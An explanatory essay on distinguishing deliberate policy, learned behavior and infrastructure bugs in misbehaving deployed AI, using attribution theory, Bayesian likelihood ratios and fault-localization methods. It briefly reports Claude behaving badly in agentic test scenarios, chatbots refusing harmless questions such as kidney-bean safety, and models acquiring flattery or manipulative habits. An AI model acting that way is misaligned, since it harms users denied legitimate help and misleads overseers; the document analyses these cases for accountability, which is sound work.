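# How outsiders can tell policy, learned behavior and bugs apart when deployed AI misbehaves

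## Three kinds of cause, and why they are easily confused

Deployed AI systems, meaning those that developers have released to users, such as chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes refuse reasonable requests, invent facts, or flatter people into bad decisions. The developer may have chosen the behavior, the model may have learned it in training without anyone intending it, or the software around the model may have a bug. Users, journalists, researchers, auditors and regulators often have to work out which it was from the system's answers alone.

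Outsiders have practical reasons to tell these causes apart. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a scheme for writing up AI failures the way doctors write up cases, describes two models that state falsehoods. One does so because its training data contained errors, the other because its standing instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. Editing those instructions might fix the second model but would not help the first. Blame also depends on the cause. Someone approved a policy and can answer for it. With a learned behavior, the question is what testing the developer did, and with a bug, it is how quickly anyone noticed.

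**Deliberate policy** is behavior that someone with authority over the system chose, through an instruction, a setting, a filter or a training target. **Learned behavior** is behavior that the model acquired in training but nobody chose. An **infrastructure bug** is a fault in the software or hardware around the model that makes the system depart from what its builders specified.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil kidney beans so that they are not poisonous, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with that. Any of three causes could produce this same reply. It could be deliberate policy. The company's lawyers may have worried about liability and had an engineer instruct the chatbot to decline every question about poisoning. It could be learned behavior. Training may have rewarded the model for turning away people who wanted to make poisons, and the model learned to refuse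 any message containing the word "poisonous". Or it could be an infrastructure bug. The program that screens incoming messages may have timed out, and the code around it, contrary to its design, treated the missing result as "dangerous".

### The layers an answer passes through

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that predicts text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many other components operate between the weights and the user, and according to an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the cause of a surprising answer is "rarely just one thing."

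A question typically goes first to the harness, the program that manages the model's tools, memory and settings. The harness combines the question with the earlier conversation and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which are placed before the user's message. A filter may check the question for forbidden content. A router decides which model, or which copy of it on which machine, will handle the request. The model then uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling program picks one. This repeats, with each new token added to the text, until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the answer and block it before the user sees anything. The order of these steps varies by product. Engineers call the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers the serving stack, which includes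 routing, sampling and caching (storing results for reuse).

Not every cause can sit in every layer.

| Layer | Deliberate policy | Learned behavior | Infrastructure bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A refusal that the developer trained for | A refusal that spread to harmless questions | A server that loads damaged or outdated weights |
| System prompt | An instruction to decline a topic | None in the text itself, though the model may overreact to it | An error that cuts the prompt short or inserts an old version |
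| Filters | A rule, or a threshold for blocking | The mistakes of a filter that is itself a trained model | A timeout that counts as "dangerous" |
| Sampling | A chosen degree of randomness | None | Code that picks the wrong token |
| Routing | A rule that sends sensitive questions to a stricter model | The misjudgments of a trained router | An error that sends requests to the wrong model |
| Harness | A default, such as how long the model may reason | None in the code itself | A fault that loses part of the conversation |

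The weights are the hardest layer to sort out, because the same numbers produce both chosen and unchosen behavior. Unchosen behavior also has several possible origins. Anthropic considered three when it investigated why its Claude model had behaved badly in test scenarios where it acted as an agent. Behavioral training might have accidentally rewarded the conduct, training for other abilities might have generalized badly, or safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on habits from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. Anthropic concluded that the gap was largely responsible.

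Errors in the training software are hard to place in the table. If a faulty program awards points for wrong answers during training, the program has a bug in the everyday sense, but users encounter a disposition in the weights that nobody chose. By the definitions above, that disposition is learned behavior, even though a bug caused it.

Removing layers can show which one causes a behavior. CSET recounts that users found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, would not criticize China's ruling party, and that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently. For the questions those people tried, the refusals must have come from the surrounding system. Training may still have put other refusals into the weights.

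### Where it happened and whether anyone meant it

Tracing a failure to a layer, such as the system prompt, does not establish whether people intended the effect, foresaw it or knew of it at all. Public arguments about AI failures regularly confuse where a failure came from with what people intended.

People intend an effect when they make a choice in order to bring it about. They foresee an effect when they expect it and would rather avoid it, but go ahead anyway. An effect is unnoticed while nobody responsible knows of it. In the kidney bean example, the lawyers wanted to stop the chatbot from advising people who had already swallowed something. If they realized that the instruction would also turn away cooks and accepted that, they foresaw the refusal. If they never thought of cooks, it went unnoticed. The system prompt is identical either way, so an outsider who obtains it learns where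 the refusal came from but can't tell whether the lawyers foresaw it.

In *On malfunctioning software*, the philosophers of technology Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) address a similar question by comparing a car that pollutes with an oven that scorches the kitchen floor. No designer wants either effect, but engineers knowingly build cars that pollute, while it is hard to imagine anyone knowingly making or buying such an oven. Floridi and colleagues base the distinction on whether the effect is avoidable, not on what the engineers knew. The scorching is a malfunction because other ovens cook without burning the floor, whereas the exhaust is a regrettable feature because an engine that burns fuel produces it. The alternative has to be comparably useful and available without extraordinary effort, and the three philosophers expect the verdict on cars to change as clean vehicles become common.

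An outsider can apply this test by putting the kidney-bean question to several rival chatbots. If they answer it but still refuse to explain how to extract a poison, then the first chatbot's refusal is avoidable and it is doing something wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether a person chose the refusal, because a bad policy is avoidable too.

Some cases combine causes, as when a developer chooses a setting for one reason and it also has an unwanted effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes how Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 because some users were waiting too long for answers. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks at the lower setting. Users found the agent noticeably less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April.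 The company had expected a small loss of quality but evidently did not foresee how much users would mind, so calling the whole episode "policy" is misleading about the damage, even though the setting itself was a deliberate choice.

Two more faults arrived in the weeks after that first change. A new line in the system prompt, meant to make answers shorter, hurt the quality of code. The other fault, which the programmer Willison (2026) singled out, was a bug in software that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour, but kept clearing it on every later turn. The decline therefore had no single cause. Because the changes reached different users at different times, Anthropic wrote, their combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation."

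A learned quirk can also become policy. Suppose a model drifts during training into ending every answer with a question, without anyone asking for it. A product manager then notices that users stay longer and decides to leave the habit alone. The habit is learned in origin but deliberate from the day of that decision. An engineer's awareness of it would not be enough, because policy requires a choice by someone with the authority to make it. Investigators therefore most need to establish when people with that authority found out about the habit and what they did next.

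OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faces a formal version of this choice with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the document, and the company then works to adjust either the behavior or the document. If it adjusts the document, the learned behavior becomes policy without any change to the model.

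Policy can also hide learned behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. The company chose the personality but did not notice that the reward favored goblin metaphors. It later added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, that begins "Never talk about goblins" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). Someone who saw only that line could easily mistake it for an eccentric corporate rule, when it was added to suppress a habit learned in training.

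### Bugs and specifications

Developers use the word "bug" more loosely than the definition above. OpenAI writes that it treats behavior mistakenly taught in training as "a serious bug", even though no software around the model has failed. So when a company says "a bug" caused an incident, the cause could be learned behavior or a broken server.

In the stricter sense, a bug exists only relative to a specification, the written or implied statement of what a system is supposed to do. In the earlier example of the screening program that timed out, the refusal is a bug if the engineers had agreed that the code should try again, but policy if they had agreed that it should refuse whenever a verdict is missing, a cautious arrangement that engineers call failing closed. The code could be identical in both cases, and outsiders seldom get to read the agreement that distinguishes them.

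Something is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", in the theorist Raymond Turner's phrase, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. When a system disagrees with its specification, someone corrects the system, whereas a description that disagrees with the system is itself corrected. Turner concedes that this is an idealization, since people also revise specifications that prove too costly or fail to capture what users wanted. The encyclopedia's entry also describes a series of levels, from somebody's intention through a specification, an algorithm and program code to the running machine. Each level sets the standard for the one below, so a system can be correct by one standard and wrong by another. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine fails to carry out its program,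 from errors of conclusion, where it carries out the program properly but does not accomplish its task.

Floridi and colleagues argue that, hardware failures aside, what people call software malfunctions are errors of design or specification, for which the designer is responsible. Suppose a programmer wants software that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes code that adds them. Every copy of the software will add. In their view, the programmer made a design error, but no copy malfunctions, because each does exactly what its code prescribes.

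If that were right, a developer could never blame the software. But de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument wrongly depends on engineers having complete control over what a machine does and on software being a self-contained unit. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and that so many parties help create and run it that its performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or design error. In his summary of the paper, which has the same title, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

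Language models strengthen the reply. Nobody writes their weights line by line, so "design error" is a strained name for a disposition that emerged from billions of small adjustments. The original argument is still useful because identical copies share a design. A behavior that every copy shows, on every machine, is unlikely to come from one faulty computer, though it may come from faulty code. Floridi and colleagues mention a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online. Every copy reused the name of a file the operating system needs to start up, and the update left several thousand computers unable to start.

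Published specifications let outsiders compare a model's behavior with what its developer intended. OpenAI argues that publishing its intentions helps outsiders tell bugs from features, and for many refusals it does. If a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan and the chatbot lectures them about ethics, it is violating an example in the Model Spec, so OpenAI probably does not want the lecture. But the Model Spec leaves out much of the product around the model, such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement, and OpenAI does not offer it as a record of every internal policy. OpenAI also usually writes it for behavior up to three months ahead, so a mismatch may mean only that training has not caught up. *Claude’s constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, includes a similar warning that the model's behavior may not always match its ideals. A departure from such a document is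 decent evidence that the developer did not want the behavior, but it does little to show whether the cause was learned behavior or an infrastructure bug.

Where there is no published specification, users rely on their own expectations to decide what counts as a bug, and their judgments are unreliable. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined 7,401 closed and fixed issue reports from five open-source Java projects. They read each report and its discussion, checked the code change where the text left doubt, and classified the report by the kind of work the fix required. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as requests for improvements, new features or better documentation. That share ranged from about 25% to 41% across the projects. Only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests turned out to be bugs.

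A user of the web server Tomcat complained that the program ignored a setting. The program was working correctly, but the manual had misspelled the setting, so the developers corrected the manual. Herzig and colleagues suspect that most mislabeling arises because users regard anything they didn't expect as a bug, many reporting forms select "bug" by default, and hardly anyone corrects the label once the problem is resolved.

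The one-third figure depends on their rules. They counted a change that brings an existing feature into line with its documentation as an improvement, while a stricter reader would call it a clear bug. They also studied conventional programs with readable source code, so the percentage should not be applied to chatbots, but the lopsidedness is worth remembering when many users report that an AI system is "broken".

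### Weighing a clue

Because the three causes share symptoms, a single observation rarely proves which one is at work, and an investigator has to judge how much each observation should shift opinion. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a clue if one cause is at work divided by its probability if another is. A clue with a ratio near 1 does little to distinguish the two causes. The chatbot's refusal to answer the kidney-bean question is such a clue, because all three causes would produce it.

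Suppose we also learn that the refusals began on a Tuesday afternoon, affected only people on one version of the mobile app, and stopped two days later without an announcement. Policy could produce this pattern if the company was running a quiet trial, and learned behavior could produce it if that version of the app briefly used a different model, but a bug in the app explains it better. To use invented numbers, suppose the pattern has a probability of 0.05 under deliberate policy, 0.10 under learned behavior and 0.60 under an infrastructure bug. The likelihood ratio is then 12 to 1 for a bug over policy, and 6 to 1 for a bug over learned behavior.

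Drawing a conclusion from these ratios requires priors, the probabilities a person gave each cause before seeing the clue. A person applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each prior by the probability of the clue under that cause, then dividing each product by the sum of all three. With equal priors of one third, the products are about 0.017, 0.033 and 0.200, which add up to 0.25. The posteriors, the probabilities after the clue, are then about 7%, 13% and 80%.

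| Cause | Probability of the clue | Equal priors | Posterior | Skewed priors | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate policy | 0.05 | 33.3% | 7% | 80% | 47% |
| Learned behavior | 0.10 | 33.3% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| Infrastructure bug | 0.60 | 33.3% | 80% | 5% | 35% |

The skewed priors belong to someone who knows that this company often restricts what its chatbot may discuss, and who therefore started at 80% for policy and only 5% for a bug. The same clue raises the probability of a bug to 35%, but policy remains more likely because the prior odds of 16 to 1 for policy over a bug outweigh the clue's ratio of 12 to 1 in the other direction. Two careful people can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still favor different causes. Another clue of equal strength would raise this person's probability of a bug to about 84%, provided that it is independent of the earlier evidence.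 Fifty more complaints from the same version of the app would not be independent, because they largely repeat what the investigator already knows.

The priors also need a source. Estimating them from how often past incidents were labeled "bug" is risky, given what Herzig and colleagues found about labels.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three causes is at work. That assumption was false in the Claude Code episode, but the calculation would still have divided 100% among single causes, with no sign of the error. An investigator who suspects a mixture can add a separate row for it, with its own prior and probability for the clue. It is often simpler to run the calculation twice, once for the layer that produced the behavior and once for what the developer knew, because a clue that is strong evidence on one question may be no evidence on the other.

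## How people attribute causes and intentions

People almost always explain a chatbot's misbehavior using habits they developed for judging one another, rather than by calculating likelihood ratios. Attribution theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of Fritz Heider's work in the 1940s and 1950s, studies those habits. Outsiders can use some of its ideas as tests, and its experiments show where untrained judgment tends to go wrong.

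### Kelley's three questions

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes by covariation, meaning that they attribute an effect to the condition that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. According to the encyclopedia article *Attribution Theory*, his model describes how people use three types of information to decide whether a behavior comes from the person or from whatever the person is responding to.

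Suppose Maria laughs at a comedian. Consensus is whether other people laugh at him too. Distinctiveness is whether she laughs at him in particular or at every comedian. Consistency is whether she laughs each time she sees him. If everyone laughs at him, and Maria always laughs at him but rarely at anyone else, he is probably funny. If nobody else laughs at him and Maria laughs at every comedian, she is probably easy to amuse. If she laughed only once, the cause is more likely something about that evening.

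Each question translates into a check on an AI system. To check consensus, an outsider puts the same question to other companies' models. To check distinctiveness, the outsider asks the same model about other topics. To check consistency, the outsider repeats the original question on other days and from other accounts. For the chatbot that wouldn't explain how long to boil kidney beans, the results might look like this:

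| Other models | Same model, other topics | Other times and accounts | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also refuse | Answers | Refusal recurs | The wording of the question, or training data and norms that the companies share |
| Answer | Refuses many harmless questions | Refusal recurs | A general caution in this system, chosen or learned |
| Answer | Answers | Refusal recurs | A narrow rule, a keyword filter, or a learned reaction to one word |
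| Answer | Varies | Refusal comes and goes | A fault, a trial on some users, routing, or chance in sampling |

These patterns narrow the possible causes, but they rarely show whether anyone chose the behavior. A rule against discussing poison and a learned aversion to the word "poisonous" can both produce the pattern in the third row. Consensus among chatbots is also weaker evidence than consensus among a comedian's audience, because developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models' responses are not independent.

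Judging whether a chatbot behaves consistently takes more tries than most people make. If a model refuses the bean question 30% of the time, purely because of randomness in sampling, a user who asks three times in fresh conversations has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing a refusal (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Two users could then disagree about whether the chatbot refuses, even though their accounts are identical. With ten tries, the chance of never seeing a refusal falls below 3%.

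OpenAI reasoned from covariation when it traced its models' goblin metaphors to the reward for a "nerdy" personality. Outsiders usually have much less to compare. *The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) tested Kelley's theory with a questionnaire describing 16 responses by other people, including emotions, opinions and accomplishments. Experimental subjects learned whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low for each response, while control subjects learned only what the response was. Someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's bad answer has as little information as the control subjects did.

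### Inferring a motive from a choice

Covariation requires repeated observations. In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis addressed the harder case of a single act in their theory of correspondent inference. An inference is correspondent when it describes the act and the person in the same terms, such as saying that a man dominated a meeting because he is dominant. Jones and Davis considered what effects the act had, whether those effects were unique to it, and how desirable people would generally find them. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) restated the theory more simply, saying that an act is most informative about a person when the person seems to have chosen it freely and few other people would have done it.

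Suppose a retailer's shopping chatbot stops recommending rival products, and the retailer says it wanted to avoid quoting outdated prices. It could have done that by leaving out all prices or linking to current ones. Only removing the rivals steers customers toward the retailer's own goods, so that effect should raise suspicion. We learn almost nothing about a developer from its chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb, since nearly every developer wants that refusal.

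Correspondent inference assumes that somebody compared the options. If a retailer trained its chatbot mostly on its own catalog, the chatbot might neglect rivals even though nobody had considered the matter. The inference is therefore good for identifying a motive once other evidence shows that somebody made a decision, but it is much weaker evidence that anybody did.

Jones and Harris also examined how well people take a lack of choice into account. In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. The exam question had told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticize it, or to pick either side. The readers estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

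When the writer had picked a side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favorable essay and 17.4 for the critical one. When the instructor had assigned the side, the essay should have been very weak evidence about the writer, yet the averages were still 44.1 and 22.9. Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap, from about 42 points to 21. Estimates varied most for the assigned favorable essay, apparently because some readers gave most weight to the assignment and others to the essay.

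Jones and Harris worried that some students hadn't paid attention or had doubted the cover story, so they ran a second experiment that presented the essay as a speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. After three experiments, they concluded that people take such constraints into account, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) dispute that this is a mistake. They argue that the classic results look like errors only if we assume that situations and dispositions determine behavior with certainty, and that the results fit unbiased reasoning about an uncertain world. For example, being assigned to defend Castro doesn't guarantee an energetic defense, so an energetic one is slight evidence of sympathy for him. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how much observers should allow for the assignment,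 which nobody in the dispute recommends ignoring.

Many notorious chatbot screenshots resemble assigned essays, in that the user told the model what to write. A villain's monologue written at a user's request is poor evidence of how the model answers ordinary questions, and even weaker evidence of what its developer wants. A reader needs the whole conversation and, ideally, the system prompt before drawing either conclusion.

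### What people mean by "intentionally"

Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe studied the everyday concept of intentional action in 1997. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes one of their studies, in which participants rated how intentional 20 behaviors were. The participants agreed closely, and giving some participants a definition of "intentional" made no difference. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar) reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that support these findings.

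Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what the word means. Twenty offered only synonyms, such as "on purpose." The others mentioned four conditions with some frequency:

- a desire for an outcome (27%)
- a belief about the act or its consequences (39%)
- an intention, meaning a decision or plan to act (51%)
- awareness of the act while performing it (23%)

The students did not mention skill, but it strongly affected their judgments. Another 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to settle whether his friends will go to a movie. When David wanted tails and knew what tails meant, 81% said he tried to get tails, but only 3% said he made the coin land on tails intentionally. When the story also established that he could control the coin, 76% said he did it intentionally. Skill is thus a fifth condition for doing something intentionally, but not for trying to do it.

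A company can meet all five conditions, but often only if we combine what several people want, know and do. An executive wants lower costs, an analyst predicts that answers will get worse, a manager approves the change, and the engineer who makes it may not know about the prediction. To show that the company acted intentionally, an investigator needs evidence that the prediction reached whoever made the decision. The skill condition also deserves more attention than it gets, because developers can easily add a slanted sentence to a system prompt but have imprecise control over training. Anyone who accuses them of training a subtle political bias into the weights is assuming an ability they may not have.

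A broken server meets none of the five conditions for intentional action, but whether a language model can meet them is disputed. A model can write down a goal, make a plan and carry it out, which at least resembles desire, belief and intention, and it may have plenty of skill. Awareness is the hardest condition to establish. Sorting the causes of misbehavior does not depend on resolving this dispute. Even if a model's deception of a user were fully intentional, it would still be learned behavior unless someone with authority over the system had chosen it.

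Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, found that people explain intentional acts with reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led someone to act, and unintentional acts with mechanical causes. One group rated how intentional 20 behaviors were, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with the type of explanation another group gave. The type of explanation also affected how intentional an act seemed. Malle attached either a reason or a cause to two ambiguous acts, driving above the speed limit and interrupting one's mother. Readers judged the same act intentional when they saw a reason and unintentional when they saw a cause.

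A company can therefore shape opinion through phrasing alone. "We shortened answers to reduce waiting times" and "a configuration change resulted in shorter answers" could describe the same decision. Outsiders can respond to the second phrasing by asking who changed the configuration and why. If the company gives a reason, they can test it as Malle says people test each other's reasons, by comparing it with what they know about the speaker and the circumstances. For example, if a company claims it restricted answers about elections because they were inaccurate, outsiders can check whether it also restricted other topics on which its chatbot was equally inaccurate.

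Malle also reports that people wonder about different things when they observe others than when they consider themselves. In students' records of their thoughts and in three novels, 67% of observers' questions about behavior concerned intentional acts, while 73% of people's questions about their own behavior concerned unintentional behavior. Similarly, after an AI failure, reporters may ask why the company did it while engineers ask what broke, and both questions can be sensible.

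When something goes wrong, people tend to attribute their own behavior to the situation and other people's behavior to character. Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1972 that people do this for behavior in general, and the claim became a textbook finding. But Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of the published studies found an average difference close to zero, with the pattern reversed for positive events. AI failures are negative events, so developers may well be too quick to blame circumstances and critics too quick to blame character. But the research does not justify dismissing a developer's account merely because it came from the developer.

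### Why harm looks deliberate

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found a bias that matters more for this subject. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed.

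Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Another group read a version in which the program would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. The pattern recurred when Knobe asked 42 people about a lieutenant who orders a squad onto a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% called that effect intentional, while 70% said it was not intentional when the order took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 for praise.

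In the terms of the previous section, the chairman foresaw the harm but didn't intend it. Knobe cautions that ordinary usage doesn't settle what intentional action is, and philosophers disagreed about side effects long before his experiment. Investigators could misread a complaint or a headline, because "deliberately" may mean only "knowingly," or even "carelessly." When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, it knowingly accepted a small loss of quality in exchange for speed. Some users believed the company was secretly weakening Claude, which would be very different, but Knobe's results suggest that many people would call both deliberate.

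A memo that predicts a harm is strong evidence that the decision-makers foresaw it, but much weaker evidence that the harm was the point.

### Blame for machines and their makers

People see less intent when the apparent culprit is a machine. For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had 804 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave them low ratings. Some participants read that a human recruiter produced the ratings, and others that an algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm. Agreement that the culprit intended not to hire women averaged 74.8 for the human and 54.1 for the algorithm.

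The researchers enlarged their initial sample of 240 because it had not shown a statistically significant difference in outrage. That decision probably doesn't explain the result, since five further studies, which covered race, age and gender, also found less outrage at algorithms.

The gap in outrage depended on who had built the algorithm. In another experiment, outrage on a 7-point scale averaged 5.85 for a human recruiter and 5.52 for an algorithm of unstated origin. The average for the algorithm was 5.83 when participants learned that it came from a company known for its hostility to women, and 4.96 when it came from an egalitarian company. Participants learned nothing about how the bias had entered the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues mention three routes: a programmer could have written it in, the algorithm could have copied earlier human decisions, or its data could have come from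 a workplace that drove women out. A developer's reputation can reasonably affect an investigator's priors, but it can't replace evidence of how the bias got in.

Technical knowledge did not remove the effect. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm. They may have had good reason to doubt that software can be prejudiced, but prejudice in the software was not the only possible explanation.

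The results are less clear for outrage at the company than for outrage at the discrimination itself. Before hearing of any discrimination, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human recruiter (23.6 against 11.4). Learning of the discrimination then increased their anger less in the algorithm case, and the final averages of 64.5 and 60.2 did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, people were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Blaming the algorithm may therefore give a company some legal protection, but it may not reduce the anger the company faces.

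With newer AI systems, people seem ready to blame the developer under very different circumstances. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), average blame for the human involved fell from 87.5 in one condition to 36.4 in another, while blame for the AI rose from 49.2 to 68.5. Blame for the developer did not differ significantly between the two (77.8 and 82.2). In other comparisons, people blamed the human more when the AI had little agency, and the AI more when it had a moderate amount. If blame for the developer barely responds to facts that change how much people blame the human and the AI, public anger at a developer is poor evidence of what happened.

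*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) covers chatbot behavior that resembles dark patterns, the manipulative designs that some websites use to push people into choices. In a scenario called Simulated Authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. Some participants saw disclaimers about AI errors as an attempt to deflect blame. That suspicion would be well founded on an ordinary website, where someone usually designs a dark pattern on purpose. But a chatbot could have picked up an authoritative tone from its training text, so the company may be responsible for the tone without anyone having chosen it.

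Other experiments have produced different results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, reviews an experiment based on real AI failures, in which a moral violation made participants judge the AI more harshly but not its programmers, its users or the organization involved. It also describes two studies of automated driving with conflicting findings on whether the machine gets more blame or less. These experiments used different stories and asked different questions, so an average from one of them is an unreliable guide to how the public will react to a particular incident.

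The mock-juror study also uses a model of blame by Malle and colleagues. In that model, blame for an unintentional outcome depends on whether someone had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. A developer can therefore deserve severe blame for a learned behavior or an infrastructure bug. Critics don't need to prove that a company had a secret policy to hold it accountable, and they weaken their case if they claim one without evidence.

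### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the advice never to attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. As a claim about prior probabilities, it means error is much more common than malice, so an investigator should start with odds favoring error, perhaps 9 to 1.

Hanlon's razor, the advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains, is often useful. Complicated software fails constantly, and Knobe's experiments suggest that people already see too much intention in harmful effects, a tendency the razor counteracts. But error can adequately explain almost any single incident, so anyone who applied the razor as a fixed rule could watch a company mislead its users every week and never conclude that it meant to. The razor is useful only as a starting assumption that enough evidence can overturn.

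The razor also compares malice with error, while outsiders need to distinguish policy, learned behavior and bugs. Few companies want to hurt their users, but all of them make policies, and Knobe's chairman was indifferent rather than malicious. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a politically sensitive subject, a deliberate rule may well have a higher prior probability than a fault, even if malice is very unlikely. Learned behavior and infrastructure bugs both count as "error," so the razor doesn't help distinguish them.

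Repeated mistakes in the same direction are a good reason to stop assuming that they are accidental. Suppose a shopping chatbot makes five pricing mistakes, all of which benefit the retailer. If accidental mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the retailer, the chance that all five help is 1 in 32. If a policy would almost certainly produce that pattern, the likelihood ratio is about 32 to 1 in favor of policy. Someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of accident should now put the probability of policy at about 78%.

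That calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but a single fault could have caused all five. Companies also probably notice and fix mistakes that cost them money sooner than mistakes that make them money, so the surviving mistakes will favor the company even if nobody planned any of them. These mistakes become policy only once someone with authority decides to leave them alone, as with the habit of ending every answer with a question.

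A company with something to hide can also exploit people's willingness to believe in accidents. Suppose that companies with a real bug call it a bug 95% of the time, and companies concealing a policy do so 60% of the time. A bug announcement is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the bug is real as when the company is concealing a policy. The more readily the public accepts the excuse, the more often a dishonest company will benefit from using it, and the weaker the announcement becomes as evidence of a bug.

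Shadowbanning, a long-running example from social media, is the practice of reducing how many people see a user's posts without telling the user. According to Inforrm (2022), platforms such as Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally denied doing it, but their denials relied on a 2001 definition that no longer matched how they demoted posts. When users reported shadowbans, platforms blamed technical glitches, dull posts or chance, though most would admit to reducing the visibility of some content.

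Kelley Cotter calls this sort of response "black box gaslighting" in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, which draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on their community's posts, blogs and videos. Cotter argues that platforms can use their reputation for knowing their own algorithms to make users doubt what they have observed. Since users can't inspect the algorithm, they find it hard to defend even an accurate criticism. Interviews with 17 people can't establish how often their suspicions were correct, and a fall in views may be due to dull posts. But Cotter shows that a platform's denial can discourage people from gathering the evidence that would settle the matter.

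Instagram later introduced notices that tell users about the status of their accounts. *Sexy jail and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) found that affected users considered these notices inadequate. Outsiders can partly protect themselves from misleading answers by asking about effects instead of labels. A platform that defines shadowbanning narrowly enough can truthfully answer no to "Do you shadowban?" It is harder to evade a question about whether any of its systems reduced how often specific posts appeared to other users, and on what date that began.

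## Fault localization: finding the part that failed

The company behind a chatbot may not say which of its systems changed, or when. Outsiders can sometimes find out through fault localization, a family of methods software engineers use to trace a failure to the part of a system that caused it. Bisection finds the update that introduced a fault. Delta debugging finds the part of an input that triggers it. Spectrum-based localization ranks components by how strongly their use correlates with failure.

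### Bisection and delta debugging

Suppose that in January a chatbot explained how to boil kidney beans, but in June, after 64 updates, it refuses. An investigator who can still run the old versions starts with the one that followed update 32. If that version refuses, the responsible update is among the first 32, and if it answers, the update came later. Each further test halves the remaining range, so six tests can find one update among 64, and ten can find one among about a thousand.

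Bisection assumes that a fault stays once it arrives. If update 10 caused the refusals, update 20 fixed them and update 50 brought them back, the version after update 32 would answer. The search would then look only at later updates, end at update 50 and miss update 10. Outsiders also need access to the old versions. Some developers keep dated versions of their models available to programmers, but without the system prompt and filters that the app used at the time.

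Delta debugging applies a similar search to the input. The investigator splits a message that triggers the failure into two halves and tests each one alone. If neither half triggers the failure, the investigator cuts the message into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the message with each piece removed in turn. Whenever a shorter version still triggers the failure, the search continues from that version. It ends when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear.

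Suppose the kidney-bean question is eight sentences long, and the chatbot refuses only when the message includes both sentence 3, which contains the word "poisonous", and sentence 6, which mentions the user's husband. Neither half of the message triggers a refusal, because each contains only one of the two sentences. The investigator then splits the message into four pairs. No pair triggers a refusal alone, but the chatbot still refuses when the investigator removes sentences 1 and 2 from the full message. In further rounds, the investigator removes sentences 7 and 8, then 4, then 5. This leaves only sentences 3 and 6, so the investigator now knows that the chatbot reacts to their combination, which would have been hard to guess from the full message.

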